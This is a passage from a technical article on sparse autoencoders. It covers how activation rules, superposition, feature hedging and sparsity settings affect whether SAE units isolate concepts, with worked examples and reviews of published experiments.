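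Silence is also harder to interpret, because a Top-K unit can be silent even when its score is positive. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. They studied units that respond to words beginning with a given letter, and selected tokens where such a unit was silent but a more specific unit for that letter was active. With K = 20, the silent unit had a positive score on 85–96% of these tokens, so it was usually silent because its score ranked too low. A random unit had a positive score on 2–12% of them.

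In these cases, the silent unit often ranked far below the cutoff. With K at 80 or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so a slightly larger K would seldom have made it active. A researcher could find these cases by looking at the scores before selection, but would then also see the false positives that selection removes.

### Activation rules as projections

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general theory that covers the difference between ReLU and Top-K. It describes SAE training as two nested problems. The outer problem is to choose the units' directions so that the reconstruction is accurate and the activations are sparse. The inner problem is to choose the activations for each input. The encoder solves the inner problem in a restricted way, by computing the scores and then replacing them with the closest list of numbers in a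 permitted set, called the constraint set. This replacement is a projection.

The scores from the first worked example of an SAE, (1.6, 0.9, 0.3, −0.7), show how the choice of set matters:

| Activation rule | Permitted activations | Closest permitted list |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no negative numbers | (1.6, 0.9, 0.3, 0) |
| Top-K with K = 2 | no negative numbers, at most two above zero | (1.6, 0.9, 0, 0) |
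| Sparsemax | no negative numbers, sum equal to 1 | (0.85, 0.15, 0, 0) |

For Top-K, keeping the two highest scores, 1.6 and 0.9, gives a squared distance of 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, while keeping 1.6 and 0.3 would give 0.9² + 0.7² = 1.30. JumpReLU adds a shifted ReLU to a shifted on-or-off function, which is itself a projection onto lists of zeros and ones.

Top-K is a relative rule because it limits how many numbers in the whole list can be positive, unlike ReLU and JumpReLU, which are absolute rules that treat each number separately.

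Hindupur and colleagues argue that every activation rule carries an assumption about how concepts are arranged, because a unit can match a concept only if its region can match the concept's shape. For ReLU and JumpReLU, the assumption is that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest, and the ReLU theorem states this condition exactly. The assumption concerns selectivity, since a unit can still respond to a concept that it can't isolate. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) overstate the limitation in their blog post on the theory, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, when they write that a unit will never activate for a concept outside the bounds set by its SAE's constraint set. The ReLU unit x − 1.5, for instance, does activate for the mixed reviews, although it can't isolate them.

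### Separation by angle

Hindupur and colleagues conclude that Top-K requires concepts to be separable by angle, meaning that they must lie in different directions from a common centre. Their formula for Top-K gives the units no individual biases, so doubling an input's distance from the centre doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The inputs that activate each unit therefore form wedges with their tips at the centre.

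A Top-K unit can isolate a concept that a ReLU unit can't. Suppose the concept is the single point (1, 1) and the other data are at (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−1, −1). The concept lies inside the triangle formed by the other points, so no flat boundary separates it from them. A Top-K SAE with K = 1 activates only the unit with the highest positive score. If its three units have weights (1, 1), (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5), their scores at (1, 1) are 2, 1.5 and 1.5, so the first unit is active. At (3, 0) and (0, 3) another unit scores higher, and at (−1, −1) no score is positive. The first unit therefore isolates the concept, but it couldn't if the other data included (5, 5), which lies in the same direction as (1, 1).

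This account doesn't cover the review examples, because they rely on each unit having its own bias. A line has only two directions, so a unit without a bias is active on at most one side of the centre and can't isolate "mixed review" or "strong opinion". Zhang and colleagues include a bias for each unit, so the Top-K units they analyse can also separate concepts by distance along a single direction. The two accounts may differ little in practice, because if some component of the activations hardly varied, the weights on that component could serve as biases.

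How much these assumptions matter depends on how networks arrange their concepts. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some concepts are not linearly separable, including features that depend on the length of the activation vector, categories that form a hierarchy, and days of the week arranged in a circle. The circle is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the days form seven tight clusters around it, a straight line can separate any one day from the others, and a ReLU unit could isolate "Tuesday".

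Their other concern is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the examples of a concept vary. They cite truth as a concept that one direction can represent, while the days of the week need two. Concepts that vary in more directions tend to need more active units to reconstruct. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can adapt because their number of active units can vary between inputs, but Top-K SAEs allow the same number for every input.

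Suppose K = 20, and one concept varies in 50 directions while another varies in 5. The SAE will probably reconstruct the 50-dimensional concept poorly. The 5-dimensional concept may leave about 15 of the 20 places free, and any other units with positive scores can fill them, including units that would otherwise match a different concept. Differences in dimension affect reconstruction directly, but they affect isolation only by changing which units are active.

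### An encoder based on distance

Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder, to handle both problems. Each unit has a prototype, which is a point in activation space, and its score depends on how close the input is to that point:

scoreᵢ = −λ‖x − wᵢ‖²

Here wᵢ is the prototype of unit i and λ is a positive number learned during training. Using distance lets a unit distinguish inputs that lie in the same direction but at different distances from the centre.

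SpaDE then applies sparsemax, shown in the table's last row, which subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero. The amount is whatever makes the activations sum to 1. The number of active units can therefore vary, since one unit may have an activation of 1 or many units may share the total.

On the review data, with prototypes at 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5 and λ = 1, the scores at x = 2 are −2.25, −0.25 and −6.25, and only the middle unit is active. At x = 1.4, the activations are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The middle unit is active between 1.25 and 3.75, so it isolates the mixed reviews. With λ = 0.1, the scores are closer together and the middle unit is active on every review. For these prototypes, the middle unit isolates the mixed reviews only if λ is at least 0.5.

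Hindupur and colleagues describe the region of a SpaDE unit as a union of convex pieces near its prototype. This union is always convex. A unit is active exactly when the amounts by which other units outscore it add up to less than 1. The difference between two scores changes linearly with x, because both scores contain the term −λ‖x‖², which cancels. At any point on the segment between two inputs, this total is therefore at most a weighted average of the totals at the two ends. So if the unit is active at both ends, it is active everywhere between them.

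A single SpaDE unit therefore can't isolate "strong opinion", although a Top-K unit with K = 2 can. In a finite dataset, a SpaDE unit can isolate any concept that a conjunction of ReLU units can. The SpaDE unit's prototype goes inside the conjunction's region, and a competing prototype goes at its mirror image across each boundary. The points nearest to the unit's prototype are then exactly those in the region, and with a large enough λ the unit is inactive on all data outside the region. A curved or divided concept still needs several units.

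Because the activations sum to 1, the units' contribution to the reconstruction is a weighted average of fixed points, one for each unit. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat concepts as points from ordinary SAEs, which treat them as directions. Adding directions can produce reconstructions of any size, while averaging points keeps them within a bounded convex hull. The fixed sum also prevents the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. SpaDE's training instead uses a penalty that multiplies each activation by the squared distance from the input to that unit's prototype, which pulls the prototypes towards the data that activate them.

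Hindupur and colleagues warn that if SpaDE's activations are too sparse, its units may capture special cases instead of whole concepts. Several units might then divide the mixed reviews among them, each with perfect precision but low recall. Hindupur and colleagues also note that SpaDE assumes distance separates concepts, and that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. But a text can be both legal and French, so a unit for either concept would need a region that includes such texts even when the other unit's prototype is closer.

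## How superposition makes a unit respond to the wrong concepts

When features are in superposition, their directions overlap, so a unit whose weights match one feature also responds partly to the others. This interference can activate the unit on inputs unrelated to its concept, even when the concept is a single direction.

### Five features in a plane

Suppose a plane contains five features, each a direction of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two features is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for the other pairs. Let unit 1 point in the same direction as feature 1. When feature 1 is present alone with strength s, the unit's score before adding the bias is s. When either neighbour, feature 2 or feature 5, is present alone with the same strength, the score is 0.309s.

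Suppose that every input contains one feature, with a strength between m and 1. The weakest instance of feature 1 scores m, and the strongest instance of a neighbour scores 0.309. A ReLU unit's bias can put the cutoff between these scores, and so isolate feature 1, exactly when m is greater than 0.309 (cos 72°). If m is 0.309 or less, changing the direction of the weights doesn't help. The point halfway between features 2 and 5 at full strength is 0.309 times feature 1, so the convex hull of feature 1's inputs meets the convex hull of the other inputs.

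Suppose instead that strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the five features are equally common. With a cutoff of 0, unit 1 is active on every instance of features 1, 2 and 5, which gives an F1 of 0.5. Its best cutoff is 0.309, which removes every false activation but also the weakest 31% of the correct ones, for an F1 of 0.82.

A Top-K SAE with K = 1, five aligned units and no biases avoids this problem, because the ranking of its units depends only on the input's direction. Even if feature 1 has a strength of 0.01, unit 1 scores 0.01 and its neighbours score 0.003. The Top-1 SAE therefore isolates feature 1 at any positive strength, as long as no other feature is present.

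Two ReLU units can also isolate feature 1 together. One, with weights equal to feature 1 minus feature 2, is active on features 1 and 5. The other, with weights equal to feature 1 minus feature 5, is active on features 1 and 2, so only feature 1 activates both.

### Two features at once

The Top-1 SAE fails when features can occur together. Features 2 and 5 at full strength add up to 0.618 times feature 1, because their components perpendicular to feature 1 cancel. The table gives the scores of all five units, without biases, for this input and some others.

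| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Active under Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, strength 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.16 | −0.16 | 0.06 | unit 1 |
| 2, strength 1 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | unit 2 |
| 1, strength 0.618 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.19 | unit 1 |
| 2 and 5, strength 1 each | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.19 | unit 1 |
| 1 and 3, strength 1 each | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | unit 2 |

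The third and fourth rows are identical because their activation vectors are identical. No encoder can tell from that vector alone whether features 2 and 5 are active together or feature 1 is weakly active. Searching for the explanation with the fewest features would choose feature 1, even when features 2 and 5 are the active ones.

Interference can also prevent a unit from responding to its own feature. Features 1 and 3 together look like a weak feature 2, so under Top-1, unit 1 outputs zero even though feature 1 is present at full strength. If any two features can occur together, no ReLU unit can isolate feature 1, even when every feature present has a strength of 1, because the input with features 1 and 3 lies inside the convex hull of the inputs without feature 1.

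How often this happens depends on how rare the features are. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. For every input that contains only features 2 and 5, there are (1 − p)/p inputs that contain only feature 1. That is 99 if p is 1%, but 4 if p is 20%. The directions overlap equally in both cases, so whether superposition is harmless depends on how sparse the features are.

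A 2003 theorem by Donoho and Elad, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, relate to superposition, makes this more general. If μ is the largest overlap between any two features, ignoring its sign, then a description that uses k features is certain to be the only one that sparse whenever

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

For the five features, μ is 0.809 and the limit is 1.12, so the theorem guarantees a unique answer only when one feature is active at a time.

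### Three causes of failure

Interference is one of three reasons why a unit may fail to isolate a concept, and each has different remedies.

| Cause | Example | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the concept | "Mixed review" lies between two other groups on a line | Combining units, or another activation rule |
| Interference | Features 2 and 5 together activate unit 1 | Rarer features, more dimensions, sometimes a better encoder |
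| Training | A suitable unit could exist, but training produces a different one | A different loss, number of units or L0 |

Fitting a flat boundary with labels, as in the Imagenette comparison, tests for the training problem. If the boundary isolates the concept, neither shape nor interference is the cause. If no boundary isolates it, either could be the cause, because both can make the convex hulls meet. With synthetic data, a researcher can separate the two by giving every feature its own dimension, which removes interference. A concept such as "exactly one of features 1 and 2 is present" remains just as hard to isolate with a flat boundary.

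### When training can recover the features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, ask when minimising the reconstruction error guarantees that an SAE recovers the true features. They call an SAE identifiable if the best solution is unique and recovers those features. Their SAE has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. They assume that the features are independent and never negative, and that each is absent with probability S.

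They prove that aligning the SAE's units with the features minimises the error as the features become extremely sparse (S approaches 1), provided that the activation rule produces sparse activations and the SAE has at least as many units as features. If it has exactly as many units as features, no other solution has an error as low.

The sparsity condition is very demanding. The proof relies on nearly every non-empty input containing just one feature. With n features, the share of non-empty inputs with only one is

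nSⁿ⁻¹(1 − S)/(1 − Sⁿ).

If five features each occur independently on 1% of inputs, 98% of the inputs that contain any of them contain exactly one. With 16,384 features that each occur on 0.2% of inputs, an average input contains about 34, and practically none contains exactly one. For features to usually occur alone, the average number present at once must be well below one, however rare each feature is. This is unlikely in a language model, where a single word can have a meaning, a part of speech and a first letter.

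Even when only one feature is active at a time, ReLU without biases works only if no two features have a positive overlap. In D dimensions, at most 2D directions can satisfy this condition, so five in a plane cannot. In the example, feature 1 would also activate units 2 and 5. Cui and colleagues note that Top-K with a suitable K works regardless of the overlaps, which agrees with the Top-1 result above.

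The paper also describes its three conditions as necessary and supports this with counterexamples. In the sparsity counterexample, three features lie in a plane, and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions. If all three are present with equal strength, features 2 and 3 cancel and only unit 1 is active. (The paper lists feature 3 as absent, but a ReLU SAE would then recover features 1 and 2 correctly, so the printed result fits ReLU only if all three are present.) This shows that recovery can fail when features occur together, but not that it always does. In the same example, features 1 and 2 can occur together and still be recovered correctly.

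### What a one-layer encoder misses

Even when a mixture of overlapping features has a unique sparse explanation, an SAE may not find it. An SAE encoder computes its activations in a single pass, while sparse coding, an older method, searches for the best activations for each input separately. The difference between the encoder's activations and the best sparse ones is called the amortisation gap.

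O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a ReLU encoder always has such a gap if there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be present together. Their argument starts by assuming a perfect encoder:

1. When one feature is present alone, its own unit must score exactly the feature's strength, and every other unit must score zero or less.
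2. When features 1 and 2 are present together, linearity makes each unit's score the sum of its scores on the two separately. Unit 1 must still score exactly the strength of feature 1, so feature 2 must contribute exactly zero to it.
3. The same holds for every pair, so each feature must affect only its own unit. That would require as many independent scores as there are features, but the scores are linear functions of a vector with fewer dimensions, so this is impossible.

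The proof requires the activations to match the strengths exactly, whereas isolation only requires each unit to be on exactly when its feature is present. A similar argument applies to isolation if features can be arbitrarily weak. Unit 1 must stay on when a very weak feature 1 occurs with a strong feature 2, so feature 2 cannot lower its score. It must also be off when feature 2 is alone, so feature 2 cannot raise its score either. At least one feature therefore has no ReLU unit that isolates it. Requiring a minimum strength can remove this obstacle, as it did for the five features when m exceeded 0.309.

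O'Neill and colleagues point out that their theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that a one-layer encoder must fail on some sparse inputs, but not how many. Earlier work found that such encoders can succeed on most inputs from suitable random distributions.

Their experiments suggest how large the loss typically is. The data had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three present at a time. After matching units to features, they measured the average correlation between the true strengths and the strengths the encoders found. When they trained encoders directly on the true strengths, a network with an extra layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 present at a time. When the methods also had to learn the feature directions, sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the SAE. They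 didn't test Top-K, and their features were uncorrelated.

O'Neill and colleagues also compared three methods on the language model GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o described 500 units per method and predicted their activations from the descriptions. The median F1 of these predictions was 0.83 for the encoder with an extra layer and about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding. Such scores are weak evidence of isolation. Sparse coding did no better than the SAE, but O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they hadn't trained it well. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) similarly argues on theoretical grounds that closing the gap takes both an expressive enough encoder and good enough training.

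### A benchmark with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much larger test in which the true features are known. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present in each input. Some features are far more common than others, many are weakly correlated, and 10,880 form hierarchies in which a narrow feature can occur only with a broader one. Each feature is a single direction, so its shape shouldn't prevent a unit from isolating it.

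High-dimensional directions overlap less than the five in the plane. Each feature's largest overlap with any other averages about 0.15, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce the same average in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. A typical overlap is smaller, about 1/√768, or 0.036, but 34 features are present at once. Their contributions partly cancel, so their combined interference is typically about √34 × 0.036 = 0.21 times the strength of one feature. Donoho and Elad's limit would guarantee a unique answer here for at most three features at a time.

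In practice, interference did much less damage than that worst-case limit might suggest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used labels to fit a flat boundary for each of the 4,096 most common features. On new data, these boundaries had a mean precision of 0.980, recall of 0.968 and F1 of 0.974. A single ReLU unit could have had any one of these boundaries.

The trained SAEs did worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types, each with 4,096 units, on 200 million inputs, with L0 values from 15 to 45. They matched each unit to the feature closest to it in direction and counted the unit as active whenever its activation was above zero. The best type was the Matryoshka SAE, in which smaller groups of units must also reconstruct the input on their own. Its mean F1 peaked at about 0.88.

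Training therefore seems to account for more of the shortfall than interference does. About 0.09 of F1 is lost between the fitted boundaries and the best SAE, and at most 0.03 is lost before that. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers tuned a cutoff for every fitted boundary but not for the SAE units, and the two averages may cover different features. The SAEs also had only one unit for every four features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they expect SAEs for language models to have too few units as well.

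When feature strengths varied more widely, F1 fell for every type of SAE, because weak features became hard to distinguish from the interference of strong ones. The ReLU unit had the same problem when feature 1 was weaker than 0.309. Raising L0 improved recall but lowered precision.

The benchmark also gives a reason to doubt that better encoders are enough. One of the five SAE types uses matching pursuit, which picks a unit, subtracts its contribution from the input and then picks the next. This type had the best reconstruction but poor F1. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, which increased the overlaps, its reconstruction improved further but its units matched the true features less well. A more flexible encoder can evidently use accidental overlaps to reduce the error without finding the features. This doesn't conflict with O'Neill and colleagues' results, because their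 SAEs had enough units for all 16 features. However, it does mean that a smaller amortisation gap doesn't guarantee that a unit will isolate a concept.

### Mixing features that do not overlap

Training can also mix features whose directions are at right angles and so don't interfere with each other. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this in *Feature Hedging* by training an SAE with just one unit on data containing two such features. When the features occurred independently, the unit learned feature 1 alone. When feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, the unit learned a mixture of both. When the two occurred together less often than by chance, it learned feature 1 minus some of feature 2.

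Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging and trace it to the reconstruction error. One of their settings is simple enough to work out. Feature 1 occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with feature 2 on 10%, both with strength 1, and the unit has no bias. If the unit's direction is exactly feature 1, it reconstructs the 30% perfectly but misses feature 2 on the other 10%, for an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting the unit towards feature 2 by an angle θ makes the common case slightly worse and the rare case much better. The best angle satisfies

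tan 2θ = 2 × 0.1/0.3,

which gives θ = 16.8° and an error of 0.07. The loss therefore favours the mixture, even though a unit for feature 1 alone is available.

Despite the mixture, the tilted unit can still isolate feature 1 in this setting, because feature 2 never occurs without feature 1 and the unit is therefore active on exactly the right inputs. If feature 2 also occurred alone, the unit would score 0.29 on it, against 0.96 on feature 1 alone. With only two features, a bias could easily keep the unit inactive when feature 2 occurs alone. But a unit that contains small parts of hundreds of correlated features receives something much like interference, even if none of the features overlap.

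A stronger L1 penalty prevented the mixing when the features were weakly and positively correlated, but not when one occurred only with the other or when they tended not to occur together. When the features were only correlated, adding a second unit let the SAE learn them correctly. Hedging thus comes from having too few units and gets worse in smaller SAEs, whereas absorption gets worse in larger ones.

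To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 units to trained SAEs and continued the training. If the old units had contained parts of the features that the new ones took over, their directions should shift accordingly. They measured this shift and subtracted the value that random directions would give. The result was highest in SAEs with 4,096 units or fewer, but it was still above zero in the largest SAE, which had 65,536. In one case, they added a single unit, which came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old unit that changed most represented "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly for such links. These shifts are evidence that the units' directions were mixed, but they didn't count how often the mixing had activated a unit on the wrong text.

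### Too few active units

An SAE can have a unit for every feature and still mix them if its L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this with five features at right angles, with two present at a time on average. The first feature was correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When they started an SAE from this correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away from that solution. The units for the other four features each picked up part of the first one, with the same sign as the correlation. When the features were uncorrelated, the units didn't mix them. They suggest that in a language model, a unit for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", since the two topics rarely occur together.

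The cause is again the reconstruction error. In a larger test with 50 features, an average of 11 were present in each input, but the SAE could use only five units at a time. Under this limit, the trained SAE, whose units were all mixtures, had an error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. The SAE built from the true features must leave out about six features per input, while mixed units can cover a little of each. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, with two features, one active unit and no biases, mixing reduces the error whenever the features sometimes occur together. Researchers who compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0 could therefore reject the one with the right features.

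Setting L0 too high, at 18, also led to mixing, though many units remained correct. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training eventually gave the right features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many units wrong. The same pattern of mixing appeared when the researchers let the features overlap slightly, so superposition neither caused nor removed the problem.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead measured how much the units' directions overlap, since units that share parts of the same features should overlap more. In their synthetic tests, this overlap was lowest at the correct L0. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 units on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below roughly 200, and classifiers that used a few units at a time worked best near that point. They also found that L0 values below 100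 are very common in public collections of SAEs, and they conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0.

That conclusion is plausible but less certain than the synthetic results. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so the measure is better at ruling out very low settings than at finding the right one. There may also be no single right setting. At an L0 of 750, some units seemed to have become purer and others more mixed, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take as a sign that the same L0 can be too high for some units and too low for others.

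## Tests on synthetic clusters, images and sentences

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, every true feature was a single direction, so a unit rarely failed because of a feature's shape. Human labels usually apply to groups of data points, such as photographs of one kind of fish or sentences from one-star reviews, and a group can have a shape that no single unit fits. Hindupur et al. and Zhang et al. each trained SAEs on labelled groups and measured how closely the units matched them.

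### Six clusters in a plane

Hindupur and colleagues designed their simplest test so that flat boundaries would work for some concepts and fail for others. The data form six round clusters in a plane, each containing a million points and representing one concept. The clusters are spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, with their centres alternating between distances of 1 and 3 from it. The three outer clusters form a triangle whose sides pass 1.5 from the origin. A single straight line can cut off each outer cluster, but the inner clusters lie inside the triangle, so no ReLU unit can isolate any of them.

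They trained 128-unit SAEs, each with one of four encoders: ReLU, JumpReLU, Top-K or SpaDE, their own distance-based design. They calculated the F1 of each SAE's five best units for one outer cluster and one inner cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on the outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on the inner one. Top-K did fairly poorly on both, although its best unit matched the outer cluster well. The best SpaDE units scored 1 on both.

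A ReLU unit that points straight at the inner cluster has an F1 of 0.5, because it is also active on the outer clusters on either side, giving a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1. Turning the boundary by 30 degrees and adjusting the bias would exclude one of these neighbours and raise F1 to about 2/3, but training doesn't reward the turn.

The Top-K result needs a different explanation, because all six clusters lie in different directions from the origin. With K = 1 and six equally long weight vectors pointing at the six centres, each unit would be active on more than 99% of its own cluster and almost nothing else, but the smallest K tested was 4. With the same six units, an input would normally give no more than three positive scores, so a K of 4 would never turn off a unit with a positive score. Each unit would be active on three clusters and score 0.5, just as under ReLU. The trained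 SAEs had many more units, which could have competed with each other, but Hindupur and colleagues found that Top-K learned a redundant solution in which two units served as perpendicular axes for all the data, which gives good reconstructions without separating any cluster.

All four SAE types reached similar reconstruction errors. In their blog post, Hindupur and colleagues conclude that plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, the usual way to compare SAEs, cannot show how well an SAE extracts concepts.

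The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper cites this work for the claim that a single unit can fail to separate complicated concepts in both ReLU and Top-K SAEs. No ReLU unit, trained or not, can separate the inner clusters. For Top-K, the tests show only that these particular SAEs failed, since a unit that can separate them exists at K = 1.

### Parts of speech and photographs

Hindupur and colleagues also tested whether a fixed K works for concepts of different intrinsic dimension. They generated five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126, and trained SAEs with 512 units. Top-K explained 80% of the variance within a cluster only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other encoders reached 80% for nearly all clusters and settings. The researchers measured reconstruction and reported no F1 for this test, so it doesn't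 show whether the Top-K units were worse at telling the clusters apart.

To get closer to real language, the researchers trained a small two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial English-like grammar, then trained SAEs with 256 units on its activations. The concepts were parts of speech, and the best SpaDE units reached an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their scores peaked at different L0 values for different parts of speech, so no single sparsity setting suited every concept. The comparison favored the older encoders, because the researchers reported the setting with the best F1 scores for ReLU, JumpReLU and Top-K but kept a penalty strength for SpaDE that had worked on the synthetic clusters.

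Their last test used the ten Imagenette classes and activations from the image model DINOv2. SpaDE again had the best units for every class, with an F1 of 1 for tench (a freshwater fish), English springer, French horn and gas pump. It also had units for parts of objects, such as fins, church windows and dogs' ears. ReLU and JumpReLU scores varied between classes, which Hindupur and colleagues take as a sign that some classes are harder than others to separate with a flat boundary.

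That reading is less likely because the boundaries that Zhang and colleagues fitted with labels separated the same ten classes almost perfectly. Their activations came from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, but if the two models arrange the classes similarly, a nearly perfect ReLU unit was possible for most or all of the classes. The low scores would then come from training or from the small size of the SAEs, which had only 200 units for activation vectors with 768 entries.

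### Surrounded and overlapping concepts

Zhang and colleagues report their own tests in the revised version of their paper. Unlike Hindupur and colleagues, they also measured conjunctions of units.

The first tests used clusters in a plane, each holding 10,000 evenly spread points. One dataset had eight separate clusters, and another had twelve that partly overlapped. The table compares the best single unit with the best conjunction for several concepts.

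| Concept | SAE | F1 of one unit | F1 of the best conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounded by other clusters | ReLU, L0 = 9 | 0.405 | 0.887 (7 units) |
| Surrounded by other clusters | Top-K, L0 = 7 | 0.441 | 0.958 (3 units) |
| Overlaps one other cluster | ReLU, L0 = 6 | 0.710 | 0.928 (4 units) |
| Overlaps one other cluster | Top-K, L0 = 4 | 0.782 | 0.909 (5 units) |
| Overlaps three other clusters | ReLU, L0 = 7 | 0.283 | 0.626 (5 units) |

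If the ReLU unit in the top row was active on the whole surrounded cluster, its F1 of 0.405 implies a precision of about 1/4, so it was also active on roughly three of the other seven clusters. Seven units together excluded most of these, as the theorem on conjunctions predicts, but their F1 was still below 1.

The best single Top-K unit did hardly better than the best ReLU unit, although one Top-K unit could isolate the surrounded cluster when K = 1 and the competing units were suitable.

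One ReLU unit reached an F1 of 1 on an easier cluster at the edge of the data, but not in every SAE. In an SAE with an L0 of 9, the best single unit scored only 0.475 on this cluster, while three units together scored 0.996. So a concept that needs several units in a given SAE may still be simple in shape.

These figures come from the best of ten training runs with different random starting values. Zhang and colleagues justify reporting the best run on the grounds that their theorems concern what is possible. They also report averages over the ten runs, which show the same overall pattern, but scores vary considerably between runs, even the F1 of the best single unit. Someone who trains one SAE should therefore expect lower scores than those in the table.

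The tests on overlapping clusters also showed that the best available units for a concept can match another concept even better. A researcher who labelled such units from their activations would give them the other concept's name. For each concept, the researchers took all the units that were active on every one of its training points and found the region where all of these units were active together. For some concepts, this region also contained the whole of another concept. The units selected as the best match for these concepts matched a different concept better in 83% of cases for ReLU and 80% for Top-K. The figures were only 2.5% and 4.8% for concepts that lay inside another concept's region but whose own region contained no other concept.

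The units seemed to show a hierarchy among the clusters, although the labels had none. The regions for inner clusters covered 92–95% of their outer neighbours, while the regions for outer clusters covered 70–73% of their inner neighbours. This is probably because a half-plane containing an inner cluster extends outwards without limit, so it tends to include whatever lies beyond that cluster.

### Choosing which units to combine

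A large SAE has far too many possible conjunctions of units to test them all. With 10,000 units, there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ sets of five. Zhang and colleagues instead mainly combined the units with the highest individual F1 for the concept.

Ranking can go wrong when the best units duplicate each other. In the restaurant review example, suppose an SAE has the units x − 1.5, x − 1.4, x − 1.3 and 4.2 − x. For "mixed review", each of the first three has an F1 of 0.667 and excludes only the bad reviews. The last has an F1 of 0.625 and excludes most of the good ones. Ranking would combine the three near-duplicates first, leaving F1 at 0.667, and would reach 0.909 only after adding the fourth unit. Forward selection, which adds whichever unit most improves the conjunction, would reach 0.909 with just x − 1.5 and 4.2 − x.

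On synthetic data, Zhang and colleagues used SAEs small enough to test every combination of units. Ranking came close to the best possible F1 but needed more units. An exhaustive search was infeasible on images and sentences, so they compared ranking with other faster methods, including forward selection and sparse logistic regression. For ReLU SAEs, ranking achieved similar or better scores with far fewer units than the other methods. For Top-K SAEs, regression needed the fewest units, but ranking generally had the highest F1. Zhang and colleagues call ranking nearly optimal, but the exhaustive search supports this only for small SAEs on two-dimensional data. In the large SAEs, all the methods may have missed better combinations.

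### Ten image classes and five star ratings

For images, Zhang and colleagues used the ten Imagenette classes and DINOv3 activations. For text, they split Yelp reviews into sentences, embedded each sentence and labeled it with its review's star rating, which gave five classes. They trained 63 ReLU SAEs and 77 or 78 Top-K SAEs on each dataset, with expansion factors from 2 to 128 and a wide range of sparsity levels. They allowed up to 20 units in a conjunction and measured F1 on test data.

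Across all these SAEs, 13 of the 15 classes got their best ReLU score from several units combined, but 12 of the 15 got their best score overall from a single Top-K unit. Both results fit the geometry, because competition with other units gives a single Top-K unit the extra boundaries that a ReLU unit gets only in a conjunction.

On Imagenette, the best Top-K combinations reached an F1 of 0.897, closing more than half of the gap between the best ReLU combinations (0.752) and the boundaries fitted with labels (0.998). These figures seem to be averages over the classes, because a single Top-K unit reached 0.98 on tench.

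Imagenette is also an easy test of whether a unit has the intended meaning. Tench is its only fish, and English springer is its only dog. A unit that was active on every fish would get a perfect score for tench, and so would a unit that was active on a background found only in the tench photographs. The score of 0.98 shows that one unit can separate tench from nine very different classes, but not that it could separate tench from another fish, such as carp.

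The Yelp ratings are harder for two reasons. First, they form a scale, so a middle rating may lie between its neighbours, as "mixed review" does on the line. The fitted boundaries made the fewest errors on one-star sentences, at the end of the scale, and the most on four-star sentences. Second, each sentence inherits its review's rating, which it may not express. "We sat by the window" could come from a review with any number of stars. If the same sentence appears under two ratings, no encoder can isolate either rating. Combining units would help with a rating's position on the scale but not with unreliable labels, and it helped only a little for one-star sentences. In SAEs with an expansion factor of 16, three ReLU units raised F1 from 0.541 to 0.590. For tench, five ReLU units raised it from 0.446 to 0.768.

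### Why adding a unit can lower F1

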